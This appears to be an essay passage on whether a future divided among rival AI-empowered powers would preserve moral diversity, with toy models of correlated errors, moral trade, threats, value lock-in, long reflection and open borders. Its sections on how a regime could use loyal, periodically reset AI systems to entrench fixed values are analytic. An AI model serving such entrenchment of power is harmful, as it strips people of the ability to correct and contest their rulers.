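The gains from division shrink if spheres share their mistakes. If their errors are fully correlated, all four spheres are right or all four are wrong, and the expected value falls from 0.59 back to 0.2. If full correlation and independence are equally likely, the expected value is about 0.40.

Many of the worst moral errors have been common to most societies. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment. Having thousands of separate societies for much of that time did not prevent these practices from being widespread. Today people keep tens of billions of farmed animals a year in miserable conditions, and a world divided between the United States and China would have factory farms in both halves.

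Spheres are most likely to share mistakes about beings who cannot speak for themselves. Enslaved people and women protested and organised, but chickens cannot, and a company could design digital minds that never complain. AI systems that resemble one another would make shared mistakes even more likely.

Spheres could also provide better insurance against error if they deliberately covered different possibilities than if they drifted apart. Suppose two religions contradict each other and each has a 20% chance of being true. If two spheres adopt one each, the chance that one of them is right is 40%, compared with 36% if their chances of being right were independent and 20% if both adopted the same religion. But a government seems unlikely to choose a religion because its rival has already adopted the other one.

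### When one sphere is a moral catastrophe

The model so far assumes that the wrong values produce nothing of value, but the result could be worse than nothing. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes the same criticism of the product of factors, because multiplying factors between zero and one can never give a future negative value. Its examples of futures with negative value include spreading suffering wildlife across the universe and punishing wrongdoers excessively.

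Suppose each sphere also has a 10% chance of being a moral catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 10% with one sphere, 19% with two, 27% with three and 34% with four. The expected share of the world affected stays at 10%, because a catastrophe in one of four spheres affects only a quarter of the world.

How much this matters depends partly on how we combine good and bad. Suppose that two of four spheres are good, one is worthless, and one is a catastrophe as bad as a good sphere is good. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, the catastrophe cancels one good sphere, and the other is enough for nearly all possible value. If we instead cap the good and the bad separately and then add them, the second good sphere contributes nothing because the first already reaches the ceiling. The catastrophe still counts in full, so the total is zero.

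Separate counting can be extremely strict. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that a good society around one star already provides half of the achievable value, and that bad things count in the same way. Humanity might one day settle about 10²² stars. If one part in 10²² of those resources went to something bad, that would be a whole star's worth, enough to cancel half of the achievable value. OscarD finds separate counting implausible, partly because it is unclear whether to count by moments, whole lives or galaxies.

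Summing first avoids this strictness, but it has a strange result. If millions of good and bad galaxies exactly cancelled out, adding one good society around a single star could turn a worthless future into a mostly great one.

With separate counting, the case for division depends on how the badness of a catastrophe grows with its size. The next table uses the same chances and assumes that a quarter of the world is enough to achieve nearly all possible good.

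| How a catastrophe counts | 1 sphere | 2 spheres | 3 spheres | 4 spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size (a quarter of the world cancels one success) | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| In full at any size, and as much as a success | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| In full at any size, and four times as much as a success | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.79 |

If the harm from a catastrophe is proportional to the size of the sphere it happens in, dividing the future raises its expected value, because division makes a success more likely without changing the expected harm. If a catastrophe does its full harm even in a quarter of the world, division also raises the expected harm. Four spheres are then worse than one if a catastrophe counts more than about 1.6 times as much as a success.

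MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve roughly four to ten times the weight of good things, which would make the last row alarming. But he and Moorhouse doubt that badness has a limit, because it seems possible to make any terrible future twice as bad by making it bigger. That favours the first row, and so supports division. However, all of these totals weigh some people's happiness against other people's suffering, and anyone who takes the separateness of persons seriously will object to that.

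### Moral trade

The spheres in the model never interact, but parties with different values can also gain by trading. In an example from *Moral trade*, a short reference article, Greg wants Paul to be a vegetarian, and Paul wants Greg to give more to the poor. Paul agrees to give up meat if Greg gives up some luxuries and donates 1% of his income. Both think the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed his mind about what matters. The philosopher Toby Ord published a paper on such exchanges in 2015.

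MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to the distant future in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), one of the *Better Futures* essays. Suppose most people have common-sense values and would be satisfied with a utopia in the Milky Way, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach. The utilitarians would then give up only about one part in 20 billion of what they want, and the majority would give up almost nothing it cares about. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of compromise is the most likely way to get close to the best possible future.

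The deal works because the two groups want different things. Groups could also trade because one is more patient than another, more willing to take risks, or attached to particular places. On Earth, for example, the achievement sphere might protect sites on its territory that are holy to the religious sphere, and in return get to use a mountain for its telescopes.

Two groups with different values can sometimes use the same resources. If some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a hybrid good. Suppose each side controls half of all resources, and so can achieve 50% of its ideal on its own. Both sides gain a great deal by pooling their resources if the hybrid society would be 90% as good as the ideal on each view, but they should keep their halves if it would be only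 10% as good.

### Where trade has little to offer

Trade is least promising when both sides hold linear views and each wants all resources for one particular use. If one side wants to fill the universe with the most intense bliss possible, and the other with the deepest understanding, any mixture may fall far short of what each considers best. Neither side has surplus resources to trade either, because each has a use for every galaxy.

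Groups whose values seem similar can have especially little to gain from trading with each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but disagree about which god, and Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob cannot compromise by worshipping two gods at once, but either of them could probably make a good deal with Claudia. So two spheres with rival religions might gain less from trade than a religious sphere and an environmentalist one.

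Wealth could make linear views more common. Once people have enough food and comfort, they may turn to wants that never run out, such as collecting galaxies. Abundance would then not make them generous with the rest, and how well a linear view did would depend mainly on the share of resources its supporters held before any trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists would be ten times as common among people with roughly linear wants as in the whole population. If altruists made up 1% of everyone, they would be about 10% of the people competing for distant galaxies, though many of them could still have the wrong values.

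### Threats

A group can also get what it wants by threatening to make the world worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without her, whereas both sides of a moral trade think the world has improved.

If Alice carries out her threat, the damage can exceed everything gained by trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that people use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst threats. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98% of its maximum. If they count 100 times as much, it is worth 99 − 100 = −1%, which is worse than nothing. Threats do harm even if nobody carries them out, because people with the right values may be less willing to make them and could lose most of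 their resources to people without such scruples.

Advanced AI might make both trade and threats easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to provide unbreakable contracts, which would let rivals trade without trusting each other. But a power that can bind itself to a promise can probably bind itself to a threat too, and no authority above the spheres would punish extortion.

More spheres also mean more possible threats. Two spheres allow two possible threats, one in each direction, while three allow six and four allow twelve. Moorhouse suggested in reply to OscarD that the expected amount of bad things might grow with the number of actors, much as the expected amount of good things does. A single sphere would have no foreign rival to threaten, though its rulers could still threaten their own people.

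MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that if people carry out even a small but significant number of threats, a mostly great future is likely only on bounded views that add up good and bad and do not give bad things much extra weight. If people can prevent such threats, the outlook is good on all bounded views, but not on linear ones. They therefore recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifice.

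### How two or three spheres would fare

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the obstacles to reaching a good future through trade "blockers", and threats are one of several. The most obvious blocker is extinction, which a war between AI powers could cause. Competition might also shape the future more than anyone's choices do. Two rival spheres would face more competitive pressure than a single sphere, because neither could safely keep a humane practice that made it weaker. However, two spheres could negotiate limits more easily than two hundred countries could.

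Separate spheres do better against false ideas that spread easily. Such an idea might take over one sphere and never reach the other, but a border that kept it out would also keep out many good ideas. Division also limits the damage from an early decision that constrains later generations, as long as the other sphere does not make the same one.

A majority might also ban something that a minority values highly. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the bans on psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which some people value greatly. If one sphere banned the best things in life and another allowed them, those things would at least exist somewhere. But a minority in a varied sphere could bargain for an exemption, whereas a uniform sphere would have no minority to object to the ban.

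People who are still fairly poor might accept a deal that satisfies their ordinary wants and leaves distant resources to others, but once they are rich they may want those resources too. The terms of any bargain also depend on what happens without one. If two spheres would otherwise go their own ways, each can refuse a bad offer, but if they would otherwise go to war, the stronger one can demand much more.

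Concentration of power is the most serious of these obstacles for a world of two or three uniform spheres. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that a compromise could work even if only a small minority had the right values, perhaps as few as one person in a million (about 8,000 people today). In a varied world, those people might own something to bargain with. But if all power within each sphere serves a single value system, at most two or three value systems can trade.

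*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that moral trade matters only if some people, but not all, have the right values and those people have significant power. It considers this combination very specific and perhaps unlikely. In the model, only one of two uniform spheres has the right values in just 32% of cases. In 64%, both are wrong, and trade cannot help the right values because neither sphere holds them. With three spheres, the chance that some but not all are right rises to 48%.

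When fewer people hold power, they may also have less reason to spend resources on goals they share. MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor argue in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) that the gains from trade grow with the number of people who share power. Suppose each ruler can spend one unit of resources on a monument, worth 1 to that ruler and nothing to the others, or on protecting wild places, worth 0.02 to every ruler. If 100 rulers all agree to protect wild places, each gives up 1 and gains 2. If there are only two rulers, each would give up 1 and gain 0.04, so both build monuments. The argument requires rulers to have some goals in common and some of their own.

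### One better sphere instead of two

*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* presents a paper suggesting that even two alternative systems might allow comparison, healthy competition and moral trade. OscarD replied in March 2026 that they could also lead to war, threats and wasteful competition for resources in space. He would prefer the United States and China to build a single superintelligence together and aim it at whatever is truly good.

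In the model, a joint system gets one attempt. On a linear view, it beats two uniform spheres if its chance of being right is above 20%. If a quarter of all resources is enough, that chance must be above 36% to beat two independent spheres and above 49% to beat three. Cooperation might improve the odds by bringing in more points of view, or the two governments might agree on values that were inoffensive to both but wrong. Avoiding war and threats would be a reason to accept somewhat lower odds, but there would be no separate sphere left if the joint system failed.

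A single sphere could also improve its chances by correcting its errors. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that democratic institutions can continue to correct errors and accommodate reasonable pluralism in the far future, and that radically new institutions are not needed. Suppose a single varied sphere starts with a 20% chance of being right and, if it is wrong, has a 25% chance of correcting itself. Its overall chance of being right is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. That is higher than the chance for two uniform spheres that never correct themselves, even assuming that a quarter of the world is enough.

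## Would separate spheres keep reflecting, or would each fix its values?

The last comparison assumed that uniform spheres never correct their mistakes, so its conclusion depends heavily on whether they could. Past societies have eventually changed their values, often without meaning to, but advanced AI could let rulers keep theirs in force for as long as they liked.

### How AI could make values last

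Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a detailed case for this in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume that people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that an institution run by such systems could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to try it.

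The institution would need an accurate record of its values. Written rules don't cover every new circumstance, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of a new technology. But founders could spend years explaining their views to an AI system and working through hard cases with it, and later generations could ask it new questions. The record need not decay, because computers can compare copies and correct errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of a particular error, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, or about 0.001% with five copies. If copies were kept on several continents, the record would survive any local disaster.

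Somebody also has to act on the record. Rulers have always depended on generals, officials and police with ambitions of their own, but AGI systems might do all this work without any. Nobody yet knows how to give AI systems exactly the intended goals, but Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem, because its systems would not have to be cleverer than people. It could also use slow, expensive ways of checking them, because it could stop anyone from building a faster rival.

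The systems might still drift, since learning about the world can change what a mind cares about. To prevent this, the institution could reset them often and refer difficult cases to a fresh copy of the original. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), one of the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill compares consulting the original to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. The institution could also describe a case to many copies in different ways and follow the majority's answer.

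A vote among copies removes random drift, but not a change of mind that most of them share. If some argument kept persuading them, the institution could keep its systems away from that argument or stop philosophy altogether. A value system that would not survive scrutiny could then last because it was never examined. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that drift can be prevented than that values can be stored. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of change.

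The institution would also have to stop challengers. With far more loyal AI systems than there are people, it could watch everyone if necessary, though it might only need to control powerful weapons and unauthorised space travel. MacAskill thinks a dictator could eventually design both AI systems and children to approve of him, and so might not need surveillance.

A regime could build up to this gradually. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their position for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use the twenty to secure another forty. If the risk of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the risk stayed at 10%, the regime would have only a 12% chance of surviving twenty periods.

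Beliefs could also become fixed without anyone planning it, through feedback between people and AI systems that *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes. In its mathematical model, a group of 101 becomes and stays confident in a false belief if the people and the AI each give the other's stated beliefs more than a tenth of full weight. The paper acknowledges that other forces work against this but leaves open how strong they are.

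### What rivalry would keep alive

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues make their strongest claim about a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, not about two or three rival spheres. MacAskill adds that one country could lock in its own values if it kept a stable share of global power. Finnveden and colleagues also name four things that made past states unstable. Several spheres would preserve some of these better than others.

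Foreign intervention is the most obvious way a regime's fixed values could be overturned. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war. Other societies can also weaken a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other societies were plainly richer and happier. Rival spheres would put this kind of pressure on each other, which a world government would not face.

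The two powers could also bargain away their influence on each other. MacAskill describes treaties that AGI systems would enforce, with each side able to verify that the other's military and police systems obeyed the terms. Both powers would have good reason to sign, since a treaty could prevent a war. But their rulers might also agree not to broadcast into each other's territory or help each other's dissidents, and so lose harmless foreign influence along with the dangerous kind. Much the same could happen without a treaty if defence became far easier than attack. MacAskill notes that ideas could still spread in such a world, so its values would be frozen only if the borders kept ideas out too.

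Rivalry between spheres would do little to preserve the turnover of leaders that ageing and death bring about. Rulers in every sphere would want treatments that stopped ageing, and one who refused them would only lose power sooner. Caplan thought that the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, though an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged. Even if people went on dying, their successors might bring no new ideas. MacAskill cites the saying that science advances one funeral at a time, and worries that moral progress may also depend on newcomers whose values the old did not choose.

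Rivalry between spheres would do most to preserve the changes in values that come from new technology. Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread. A single institution could stop inventing things to avoid such surprises, but a sphere that stopped while its rival carried on might soon be unable to defend itself. A power that freezes its values by constantly resetting its AI systems and forbidding some lines of thought will probably also learn more slowly than one that takes chances. A dominant institution can accept slower learning, but a sphere with a dangerous neighbour may not be able to, unless defence is so easy that falling behind does no harm. This pressure would end once people had invented everything important, or sooner if the spheres all agreed to stop inventing.

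The fourth source is revolt from within. Many coups have succeeded because soldiers joined them or stood aside, which loyal AI forces would not do. A rival sphere could shelter or arm rebels, and probably would during a bitter rivalry. But both sets of rulers fear revolt at home, so an agreement not to help each other's rebels might be one of the easiest deals for them to make.

### Two frozen spheres are still locked in

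If the religious sphere and the achievement sphere both fixed their values permanently, Finnveden and colleagues would still call the result lock-in, even though two ways of life survive. On their definition, global value lock-in happens at a time if powerful actors might have adopted many different values before it, but afterward they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside that set. The smaller set can contain more than one value system. If twenty were once possible and only two remain, the other eighteen are lost, even if the remaining two differ on nearly everything. The definition would still apply if each sphere sometimes switched to the other's values, as long as neither ever tried a third.

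Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) instead describes lock-in as making key aspects of civilisation's future almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it is often hard to say what counts as possible. For example, if a ruler designed his successors to hate a reform, it would still be possible, but nobody would carry it out.

MacAskill prefers to talk about path dependence, meaning that the long-run outcome depends on events that could easily have gone differently. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might change greatly over the following centuries, but the eventual outcome could still depend on which country had won. In this view, lock-in is a large and predictable amount of path dependence, with no sharp line between it and smaller amounts.

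Having several spheres could delay global lock-in, because it would be complete only once every sphere had fixed its values. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society with a constant chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. Suppose each sphere independently has a 1% chance each year of fixing its values, and never changes them afterwards.

| Years from now | One sphere has frozen | Both of two have frozen | All of three have frozen |
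|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 40% | 25% |
| 300 | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The delay is worth having, especially if a sphere that is still changing can persuade or pressure one that has fixed its values to reconsider them. But if rulers copy each other's methods of control, the spheres will tend to fix their values at about the same time, and having separate spheres will help little.

### Does competition keep values moving?

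Robin Hanson, the economist who thinks too few cultures are left, doubts that AI would freeze values so easily. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that immortality does not make values stable. Nations, cities and firms can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and old software stops working properly even though nobody has altered it. This is a fair warning, but unlike a city, an AI sphere could keep perfect copies of its original AIs to consult or restore, if engineers could make this work.

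Hanson describes two ways values could become fixed. A single power might take over and impose its own, or competition in a stable world might leave only the values best at spreading. He thinks the second would be slow and fears the first much more. For this reason he objects to MacAskill's suggestion, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), that international rules might limit how populous any country becomes. He worries that a central power strong enough to restrain competition, even for the sake of careful moral thought, could also fix everyone's values. This is a reason to prefer several spheres to one world government. It is also a reason to avoid uniform spheres, because each would be a central power that had ended competition among the values of a large part of humanity.

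In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition can create both variety and kindness. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean where conditions are much the same almost everywhere, yet no single kind has replaced all the others. When one kind becomes common, other kinds do well by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Competition can also favour cooperation, because a group that works together usually beats individuals who fight one another. Millidge thinks that affection evolved to support cooperation and anger to punish cheats, and that societies of AI systems might develop something similar.

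Millidge adds that this happens only when the parties have roughly equal power, can gain from dealing with each other, and deal repeatedly while remembering who cheated. Two spheres could meet all these conditions, but they would lack the newcomers and specialists that keep an ocean varied. There would also be no third sphere to join the weaker one against the stronger. Millidge also considers that AI minds might merge until only one was left, and he doubts that anyone could reverse this.

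Commenters on Millidge's talk questioned whether the result would be good for people. AI systems might trust and help each other but leave humans out. Companies keep their agreements with each other in the same way, but nobody thinks a world of only companies would be worth having. Competition between spheres could also lead two governments to deal honestly with each other without helping Ruth.

Competition can also erode good values. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population in which some people are selfish and others will cooperate if they expect cooperation in return. AI systems that restrict their users to moral actions make promises of cooperation believable, which helps everyone at first. But the same restriction gives selfish people a material advantage, so the share of cooperative people falls over time, and eventually nobody uses the moral AI. Cooperation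 can survive if people may refuse to deal with each other, which is much easier with a hundred possible partners than with one. Even then, selfishness still wins in some of the model's outcomes.

Rivalry between spheres would probably keep their values changing for a while, but towards whatever helps a sphere survive. For values to improve, somebody would also have to think about which ones are right.

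### Where reflection might lead

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that the two spheres would end up agreeing, even if both did think hard about their values, with honest AI advisers and no fear of attack. People today broadly agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these help with almost any goal, and people also have social reasons to profess the same views as their neighbours. Most have done very little moral reflection, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

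MacAskill and Moorhouse make this precise by treating reflection as a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction. After *n* steps of one metre, a walker is typically about √*n* metres from the start. Two independent walkers are typically about √(2*n*) metres apart, because the squared distance between them is on average the sum of their squared distances from the start. After 10,000 steps, each is about 100 metres from the start and 141 metres from the other. The gap between them is typically √2 times each walker's distance from the start, however long they walk.

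If both walkers were also pulled 1% of the way back to the same fixed point with each step, the gap between them would level off at about 10 metres, however long they walked. The disagreement about convergence is therefore mostly about whether moral reflection has such a pull, and how strong it is.

Separate spheres might converge if moral realism is right and some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that moral realism makes convergence more likely, but they expect the truth to strike most people as strange, even alien. Some philosophers hold that believing something is wrong necessarily gives you a motive to avoid it. If so, people who suspect the truth will be demanding may prefer not to learn it. Other philosophers think you can believe something is wrong and not care, in which case everyone might discover the truth and carry on as before.

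If there are no such truths, people have less reason to converge. Two people might both decide that only happiness matters and still disagree about which experiences are happiest and what kinds of mind should have them. They might also reflect differently, because one trusts strong intuitions and the other prefers simple theories. Correcting their factual and logical mistakes would not settle which method they should use.

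The people who run a sphere may also never ask whether its values are right. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken. The rulers of the achievement sphere could spend a thousand years asking highly capable AI systems how to help people achieve more without asking why achievement should come first. Some people might go further and alter their own minds so that no evidence could weaken their religious faith or their loyalty to a party. A community could come to expect its members to do this as proof of good character.

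Others are more optimistic about convergence. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of readers of their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is right and doing it. Much moral disagreement is about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and better AI could settle many of those. The philosopher Michael Smith argued that moral debate has tended to produce agreement in the past, so we have some reason to expect more. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* replies that causes other than good reasoning could explain this record. The end of Mormon plural marriage under threat of prison is one example.

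The two sides may partly be talking about different kinds of agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will agree closely enough to share one view of the best use of whole galaxies. Two spheres could disagree about that and still both conclude that nobody should own slaves, or that people like Ruth should be free to worship. This rougher agreement seems much more likely, and it would matter more to most people alive today.

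Separate spheres could also help each other judge how well their reflection was going. Suppose a moral question has ten possible answers, and careful reflection finds the right one 30% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. If two spheres independently reach the same answer, it has a 62% chance of being right. If they disagree, each answer has only about a 25% chance, which gives both spheres a reason to think again. As with the care homes, though, agreement is little evidence if both took the same AI advice.

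### A long reflection, and the case against it

Some philosophers would like humanity to reflect at length before it settles such questions. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) includes the Global Priorities Institute's description of a period, perhaps tens of thousands of years long, in which civilisation would work out what is ultimately of value before making any irreversible decision of great importance, such as settling other stars. The best-known version of the idea is in Ord's *The Precipice*, where humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a low level, then reflect, and only then set about achieving its potential. MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which is very little time if civilisation can last for billions of years.

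In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), Hanson objects that irreversible change is ordinary. Within decades, small choices about work, family and technology add up to changes that are too hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take something like a world government. People would also get used to a static world and come to think it right. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could prolong it forever, making the reflection itself a form of lock-in.

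Ord called this a straw man in the comments on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), because neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning all change. They want to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people know the risks. This answers part of Hanson's objection, but somebody would still have to decide which steps are radical and stop anyone who took one. Two spheres might do this by treaty, without a world government, if each could check that the other was not secretly building the forbidden technology.

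*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people would reason worse in a sheltered world. In war, commerce and engineering, people do worse when they misunderstand reality or think carelessly. Without these checks, ideas might spread because they are pleasant to believe or because people who doubt them lose friends. If the economy also stopped growing, one group could gain only if another lost, and many moral arguments would become disguised claims on resources. The essay's author knows of no great advance that came from Japan's long isolation.

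This is a serious worry about a sealed sphere, but war is a poor way to learn ethics, since it rewards accurate beliefs about artillery and gives no guidance on how to treat prisoners. The essay concedes this when it relies on habits of careful thought carrying over from engineering to philosophy. A commenter pointed out that many people form their moral commitments in response to urgent suffering, which a safe world would lack. People who reflect after the urgent problems are gone may come to care about different things.

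Wei Dai argues that more time to think would not be enough, because people are bad at philosophy and don't realise it, plausible arguments and flattery easily mislead them, and much moral talk is really competition for status. He hopes people will spend a long time correcting these faults before anyone builds extremely powerful AI. Ord largely agrees, and is optimistic because moral thought has advanced so much in three thousand years, even though few people were free to take part. He thinks that if we remove the traps humanity could get stuck in, we should eventually succeed, ideally over thousands of years.

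Another commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested that past progress happened through people with different blind spots pointing out one another's errors, and good ideas gradually spreading among them. The commenter feared that a few AI systems giving very similar answers could come to dominate this exchange. If this account is right, a uniform sphere would lose much of its ability to reflect, even with unlimited time and rulers who sincerely wanted the truth. A second sphere would then add only one more set of blind spots, far fewer than the millions in a varied society.

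### Telling a reflecting sphere from a frozen one

Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition does not distinguish a society that rashly fixed its first guess from one that has thought so carefully that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it would still listen. Watching whether a society's values change does not show whether it is still reflecting, either. A sphere might revise its pension rules every year without ever asking what people owe the old, but a thoughtful society might keep its ban on slavery for ten thousand years because nobody found a good argument against it. Values can also change through fashion or accident, without any reflection.

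A better test is how a sphere responds to a reason it has not encountered before. This is unusually easy to check with AI advisers, because inspectors could run many copies of them. Inspectors could give a hundred copies a strong new argument against the official view and another hundred a weak one of the same length. If the strong argument persuades 40 copies and the weak one persuades 5, the advisers are responding to reasons. If neither persuades any, either the advisers are closed to argument or the strong argument was weaker than the inspectors thought, so inspectors would need to try several strong arguments. It would also help to vary the order of the arguments, since advisers whose conclusions depend on what they read first are reflecting less well than they appear to be.

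The sphere's response matters even more. A sphere that is still reflecting would study the copies that changed their minds and publish what they said, while one that has fixed its values would reset them and add the argument to a list of subjects its systems must avoid. Inspectors could ask to see any such list, along with a record of every reset and the reason for it. They could also ask whether advisers may tell the rulers that a founding principle is wrong, and whether any has done so.

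Rival governments would rarely grant that much access, so outsiders would have to rely on cruder signs. They could see whether people can get foreign books, whether the young ever disagree with the old, and what happens to someone who publicly says the founders were wrong. They could also look for decisions made without foreign pressure that went against the rulers' interests. A frozen sphere could stage lively debates, but they were probably staged if an observer who knew only the official doctrine could have predicted every result for thirty years.

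Outsiders would have to act on these signs early. In the example of a regime whose risk of losing power starts at 10% and halves each period, about half of its total risk comes in the first period.

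## Which arrangements would keep spheres open to exit and correction?

Rules that keep a sphere open must be in force before its rulers can close it. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) adapts Nozick's framework to a world with AGI and sorts possible futures by cultural integrity and permeability. Cultural integrity is how well a society sustains its way of life by raising children in it and winning over newcomers. Permeability is how easily people and ideas cross the society's borders.

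| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Societies keep their own character** | Enclosure: every society is sealed and nobody can leave | Uplift: many distinct societies, free movement and moral progress |
| **Societies lose their own character** | Collapse: no distinct cultures remain and no new ones can start | Takeover: one culture spreads everywhere and replaces the rest |

Ramsahoye hopes for uplift and places today's world somewhere in the middle. A takeover could happen without conquest if one catchy set of ideas crowded out the others, even though nobody planned it, or if people everywhere freely adopted the same attractive vision. Enclosure could even be pleasant if everyone happened to be born where they wanted to live, but no society would learn from another.

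The scheme measures how well a culture lasts but not how many outlooks it contains. Two uniform spheres with open borders could therefore fall in the best corner of the table, even though a world with only two ways of life is a poor meta-utopia.

Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of the essay, describes a "symmetry problem". A society can resist takeover by closing its borders and filtering what its members read, but the same defences trap members, silence dissenters and shut out criticism the society could have learned from. Removing the defences exposes it to takeover again. A selective defence that stops manipulation and lets honest argument through would solve the problem, but Aggarwal leaves open whether anyone can build one.

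Even a good filter would block a lot of honest argument. Suppose 1,000 foreign messages reach a sphere each day, of which 50 are manipulative and the rest are honest. A filter that catches 90% of the manipulative messages and wrongly stops 10% of the honest ones will block 45 manipulative messages and 95 honest ones. About two-thirds of the blocked messages are honest, and a government that finds honest criticism embarrassing has no reason to improve the filter.

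It might be better to let the reader control the filter. Ruth's own AI adviser could warn her that a message came from a foreign ministry and still let her read it. That only works if her government doesn't control the adviser.

### A minimal authority over the spheres

Ramsahoye wants sovereign states to develop into a democratic world federation that protects the movement of people and information. Each culture would have AI representatives trained to argue for its values in a "moral parliament". The federation would rely on voluntary cooperation where possible, but it might take targeted, non-violent action against a regime that trapped its people.

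Two AI powers could ignore such a federation unless it were strong enough to overrule them. But then, as with Alexander's UniGov, there is the question of who would control it. Ramsahoye would also give the federation powers well beyond UniGov's few duties. If defences against manipulation proved too weak, it would have to exclude expansionist cultures or even eliminate them. An authority with that power could itself carry out the takeover it was meant to prevent. In a uniform sphere, the ruling power would also train the AI representatives, so Ruth's views would never reach the parliament.

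A narrow treaty seems more realistic. Two powers could promise to let people leave and foreign books in, and make their trade in chips and medicines conditional on keeping that promise. Ramsahoye's test for any such arrangement is whether each member does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Suppose a ruler who closes the border gains 5 now but loses 1 in trade every year from next year on. If the ruler gives each year 90% of the weight of the year before, the lost trade adds up to 9, which is more than the gain, so the border stays open. At 80% it adds up to only 4, and the border closes. Rulers who fear losing power soon will discount the future heavily, and are also the most tempted to trap their critics. A sphere whose AI economy could make everything it needed would lose almost nothing by closing its border. The powers would therefore have to sign while they still depended on each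 other, and the treaty would weaken as that dependence faded.

### A right to leave and a duty to admit

Ramsahoye's federation would guarantee entry as well as exit. Without a federation, each power could promise to admit anyone the other allowed to leave. If 5% of a sphere of four billion people left over ten years, an equally large sphere would take in 20 million a year, or one newcomer for every 200 residents.

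A power could adopt this duty alone, without waiting for a treaty, because its own courts can enforce it by overruling border officials. It cannot make its rival open its border, though, and fear may undermine the promise. Ramsahoye expects governments to worry that migrants will bring foreign influence or help foreign hackers, and thinks some might ban entry altogether.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a gentler kind of screening in *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025). Governments could judge people by their work, their education and who will vouch for them, instead of by their passports. They could also issue collective visas, approving a community that then names 100 to 1,000 people for automatic admission. These methods would suit engineers better than Ruth, who may know nobody abroad. They would also be slow, because even in groups of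 1,000, admitting the 900 million people who Gallup estimates would like to move would require governments to approve 900,000 groups.

### Leaving without having a say

Some enthusiasts would like exit to replace politics. In a 2013 speech, the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan urged Silicon Valley to leave the old system rather than reform it, and he later imagined online communities growing into recognised "network states". The political scientist Henry Farrell criticises this tradition in *No Exit Opportunities*, published in American Affairs. He argues that people can join and leave groups freely only where the state is strong enough to keep order and is restrained by law and elections. His example is Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road as an escape from government. Ulbricht believed that competition would keep such ventures peaceful, but he tried to hire a killer when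 somebody threatened to publish his users' names.

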